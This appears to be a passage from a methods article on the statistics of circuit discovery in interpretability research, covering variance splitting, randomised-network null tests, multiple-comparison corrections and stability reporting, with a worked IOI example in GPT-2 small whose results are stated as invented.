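Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use neural network verification, which proves that a property holds for every input in a continuous region. They can certify that a circuit agrees with its network throughout such a region, or for every patched value in a given range, and that the circuit is minimal in a defined sense. These guarantees cover unsampled inputs, but they apply to one circuit and not to the procedure that found it. According to *Certified Circuits*, the approach is so far limited to small networks trained on simple image datasets.

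Resampling can be fast when a method scores each example separately and then averages, because a researcher can store the scores and recompute only the averages. In an image classifier, *Certified Circuits* needed 2.4 seconds for 1,000 resampled circuits, compared with 1.0 second for one. Storing scores doesn't speed up ACDC in this way because each removal depends on the ones before it.

### Splitting the variance of a score

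These methods identify unstable edges but not the reason for the instability. A variance model can help with that. It takes effect scores from several templates, several prompts per template and several corrupted versions of each prompt, and writes each score as

Sᵢⱼₖ = μ + aᵢ + bᵢⱼ + cᵢⱼₖ

Here μ is the edge's mean effect, aᵢ is the deviation of template i, bᵢⱼ is the further deviation of prompt j in that template, and cᵢⱼₖ is the residual for corrupted version k. The model assumes that aᵢ, bᵢⱼ and cᵢⱼₖ are independent, that each has constant variance, and that the templates are a random sample from the population of interest. The total variance is then the sum of the variances of these three terms.

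Suppose a researcher has 10 templates, 20 prompts per template and two corrupted versions of each prompt. For one edge, she obtains these invented figures:

- The variance between corrupted versions of the same prompt averages 0.020. This is the residual variance.
- The variance between prompt averages within a template is 0.040. Half the residual variance, 0.010, carries over into these averages, which leaves 0.030 for prompts.
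- The variance between template averages is 0.052. Prompts contribute 0.030/20 and residuals 0.020/40 to this, which leaves 0.050 for templates.

Templates therefore account for 50% of the variance, prompts for 30% and residuals for 20%. The variance of the edge's overall average is 0.050/10 + 0.030/200 + 0.020/400, or 0.0052. Doubling the number of prompts per template lowers it only to 0.0051, while doubling the number of templates halves it.

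| Largest share | Likely reason | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Template | The edge's effect depends on sentence form | Add templates, and check whether circuits from different templates work on one another |
| Prompt | The effect depends on something that varies within a template, such as name order or word choice | Add prompts, and use matched prompts to find the property responsible |
| Residual | The effect depends on the corrupted prompt | Average over several corruptions, or define the corruption more narrowly |

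The share of variance due to templates is usually the hardest to estimate. With 10 templates, the standard error of the template variance is nearly half of its value, so if the estimated share is 50%, the true share could easily be 35% or 60%. A large share is a reason to look at the templates separately, but it doesn't prove that the model uses different mechanisms for them.

Méloux and colleagues (ICML 2026) call for a related split, between real variation in an edge's effect and error in the method that approximates it. They consider approximation error an engineering problem, whereas a lot of real variation would limit how general any single mechanism can be. The residual above doesn't isolate approximation error, because EAP can make the same mistake on every prompt. Measuring that error requires exact patching on at least some of the same prompt pairs.

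### Null controls and multiple comparisons

A stable result can still be an artefact of the method. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions whose activity predicted the emotions shown. The standard analysis had tested many regions without correcting for how many would pass by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretability has similar problems, because several of its methods give plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

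They propose a test that takes a trained network, an interpretability method and a statistic for how well an explanation fits. The researcher applies the same method to B copies of the network with randomised weights. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random copies that fit at least as well) / (B + 1)

It rests on the assumption that the random copies are a meaningful alternative to the trained network.

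The team tried the test on probes, which are classifiers that predict a property from a network's activations. In each of three experiments, they compared a trained network with 20 randomised copies.

- Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing at every layer of BERT, an older language model. At no layer could the test distinguish them from probes on the random copies.
- Probes for parts of speech also beat guessing, but only the middle layers of BERT did significantly better than the random copies.
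- Probes on Pythia-160M predicted the latitude and longitude of named places. The random copies kept the trained token embeddings, which already contained some of this information. The trained network's later layers still did clearly better.

The sentiment result leaves open the possibility that BERT's layers contain something useful. With 20 random copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. If one random copy does as well as the trained network, the p-value rises to 0.095 and the result is no longer significant. Correcting for 12 layers would require a p-value of about 0.004 or lower, which takes at least 239 copies.

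None of the three experiments tested a circuit, and applying the test to one would require a careful choice of statistic. In IOI, a random network is no more likely to predict the correct name than the other name, so the denominator of the usual faithfulness score would be close to zero. It would be safer to measure the share of prompts on which the circuit and the network it came from rank the same name higher. Méloux and colleagues call eliminating dead-salmon artefacts a very low bar. Comparing the circuit with randomly chosen circuits of the same size in the trained model is more demanding.

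Testing edges one by one creates the same multiple-comparisons problem that the salmon study had. If none of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges had any effect, about 1,625 would appear significant in tests at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%. To count as significant, an edge's average effect must then be about 4.8 standard errors from zero.

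The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it controls the expected share of false positives among the selected edges. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last rank k at which the p-value is at most 0.05 × k/32,491, and selects the first k edges. If k is 600, the cut-off is about 0.0009. The usual guarantee assumes that the tests are independent or positively related in a certain way, which may not hold when edges share activations.

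With enough prompts, an edge with a tiny but steady effect will pass under either correction, so a researcher also has to choose the smallest effect that matters.

### Distributions over circuits

Selection rules return one circuit even when the data support several. In their ICML 2026 study, Méloux and colleagues suggest reporting a probability distribution over possible circuits instead. In a Bayesian version, the researcher chooses a prior, which might favour small circuits, specifies how likely the observed scores would be under each circuit, and obtains a posterior probability for each. The dead-salmon paper notes that the posterior stays spread out when several explanations fit equally well, however much data the researcher collects. Both papers leave such a method to future work. Its results would depend on the prior and on how realistically the scores are modelled. There are also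 too many possible circuits to check individually, since GPT-2 small's edges have 2 to the power of 32,491 subsets.

A set of bootstrapped circuits is a rough substitute, and it contains more information than a list of how often each edge appears. For example, if edges A and B each appear in half of 100 circuits, the set also shows how often they appear together.

| | Both | Only A | Only B | Neither |
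|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B vary independently | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| A and B replace each other | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

A threshold on how often each edge appears ignores which edges appear together. If every circuit contains exactly one of two edges, this suggests that the two do the same job. Removing both from the full model would test this.

### Reporting standards

Méloux and colleagues recommend rerunning discovery on bootstrap datasets and reporting the mean Jaccard index between the circuits, along with the coefficient of variation of the circuit error. They also ask researchers to justify their settings, show how the circuit changes with those settings, and repeat the analysis with corruptions of different strengths. They suggest calling a circuit stable if the mean Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples, and adding a caveat to circuits that fall below that. They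 stress that this threshold is preliminary.

Their own bootstrapped circuits averaged 0.561 and so would mostly need the caveat, although GPT-2 small's single-edge circuit for subject-verb agreement would pass.

The bar also means different things for circuits of different sizes. A seven-edge circuit fails if one edge changes. A 300-edge circuit can lose 33 edges and gain 33 others and still have an index of 0.80. At the other extreme, two random circuits that each contain 90% of a model's edges have an index of 0.9/1.1, or 0.82, so they pass by chance. A simple correction is

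(J − J₀) / (1 − J₀)

where J₀ is the index expected for random circuits of the same size. The corrected value is 0 for the two random circuits and 1 for identical ones.

Interchangeable edges can keep a good circuit below the bar permanently. Suppose a circuit has 60 fixed edges and 40 places that either of two edges can fill. If discovery chooses between them at random, two circuits share about 80 of their 100 edges and have an index of 80/120, or 0.67. Every circuit might work perfectly, and more prompts would not raise the figure. Something like this may have happened in the copying experiments of Bayat Makou and colleagues, where circuits from the same frequency band fell short of 0.8 in all five models but transferred between draws with almost no loss. (They came from new datasets, so this is not exactly the test that Méloux and colleagues propose.)

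The Jaccard index also gives a trivial edge as much weight as an essential one. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a weighted measure might reveal a stable core. One possible measure divides the total effect size of the shared edges by the total for all edges in either circuit. If two circuits share edges with effects of 0.30 and 0.15 and each has one other edge with an effect of 0.08, the ordinary index is 0.50 and the weighted one is 0.45/0.61, or 0.74.

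Resampling prompts leaves out the error from the choice of templates, so researchers would have to resample whole templates to include it. The index is therefore useful for describing how much a method's output varies, but it is a poor pass mark unless researchers also report the circuit's size, the chance level and the results of transfer tests.

### One IOI study from start to finish

An imaginary study of IOI in GPT-2 small, with all results invented, can illustrate the order in which the methods fit together.

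The researcher first defines her population as short English sentences with two names in either order. She writes 60 templates and uses 40 for discovery, 10 for choosing a circuit and 10 for the final test. From each template she makes 20 prompts, half ABBA and half BABA, and she pairs each prompt with two corrupted versions, which gives 1,600 prompt pairs for discovery.

Exact patching of every edge on every pair would take about 104 million runs of the model, so she uses EAP-IG (CEAP would be an alternative) and stores each edge's score on each pair. To check these scores, she uses exact patching for the 200 edges nearest the cut-off on 100 pairs, which takes about 40,000 runs. She then drops five edges that EAP-IG had scored far too high.

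She then splits the variance of the scores. For a typical high-scoring edge, templates account for 50%, prompts for 30% and residuals for 20%. With 40 templates and 800 prompts, templates account for about 96% of the remaining error in the edge's average, so adding more prompts from the same templates would barely reduce it. For about 30 edges, name order explains most of the variation between prompts, so she decides to report results for ABBA and BABA separately. If she had not suspected name order, clustering the prompts by their scores might have revealed its effect.

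For stability selection, she splits the 40 templates into random halves 100 times and selects the top 300 edges from each half. Of the selected edges, 210 appear in at least 90% of the 200 resulting circuits, and another 180 appear in 20% to 90%. The bound on false selections is 300²/(0.8 × 32,491), or about 3.5. The mean Jaccard index between the circuits is 0.71, well above the 0.005 expected by chance but below the threshold of 0.8.

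On the 10 templates reserved for choosing a circuit, the 210 stable edges have a faithfulness of 0.72, compared with 0.87 for the ordinary top 300. She finds 12 pairs of edges where nearly every circuit contains one of the two but few contain both. Removing both edges of a pair from the full model does far more damage than the combined damage from removing each one alone. She adds all 24 edges to the circuit, which raises faithfulness to 0.85. The bound on false selections doesn't cover these additions, so she lists them separately.

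Next, she runs the full procedure on 99 copies of GPT-2 small with random weights. The trained model and its circuit prefer the same name on 97% of prompts, while agreement is at most 68% for the random copies. The p-value is 1/100, which is evidence against the hypothesis that her procedure would find an equally good circuit in any network with this architecture.

She uses the last 10 templates only after that. Faithfulness is 0.83 overall, 0.78 on ABBA prompts and 0.88 on BABA prompts. It is at least 0.75 on nine of the templates but 0.41 on the tenth, which mentions both names again before the final "to".

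She can claim that 234 edges recover most of the behaviour on new templates of the kinds she sampled, and that 210 of them recur reliably when the templates change. Another circuit might do as well, because 12 pairs of edges in her data seem able to replace each other. She also reports the template on which her circuit failed, since the model may handle sentences of that form with edges the circuit lacks.
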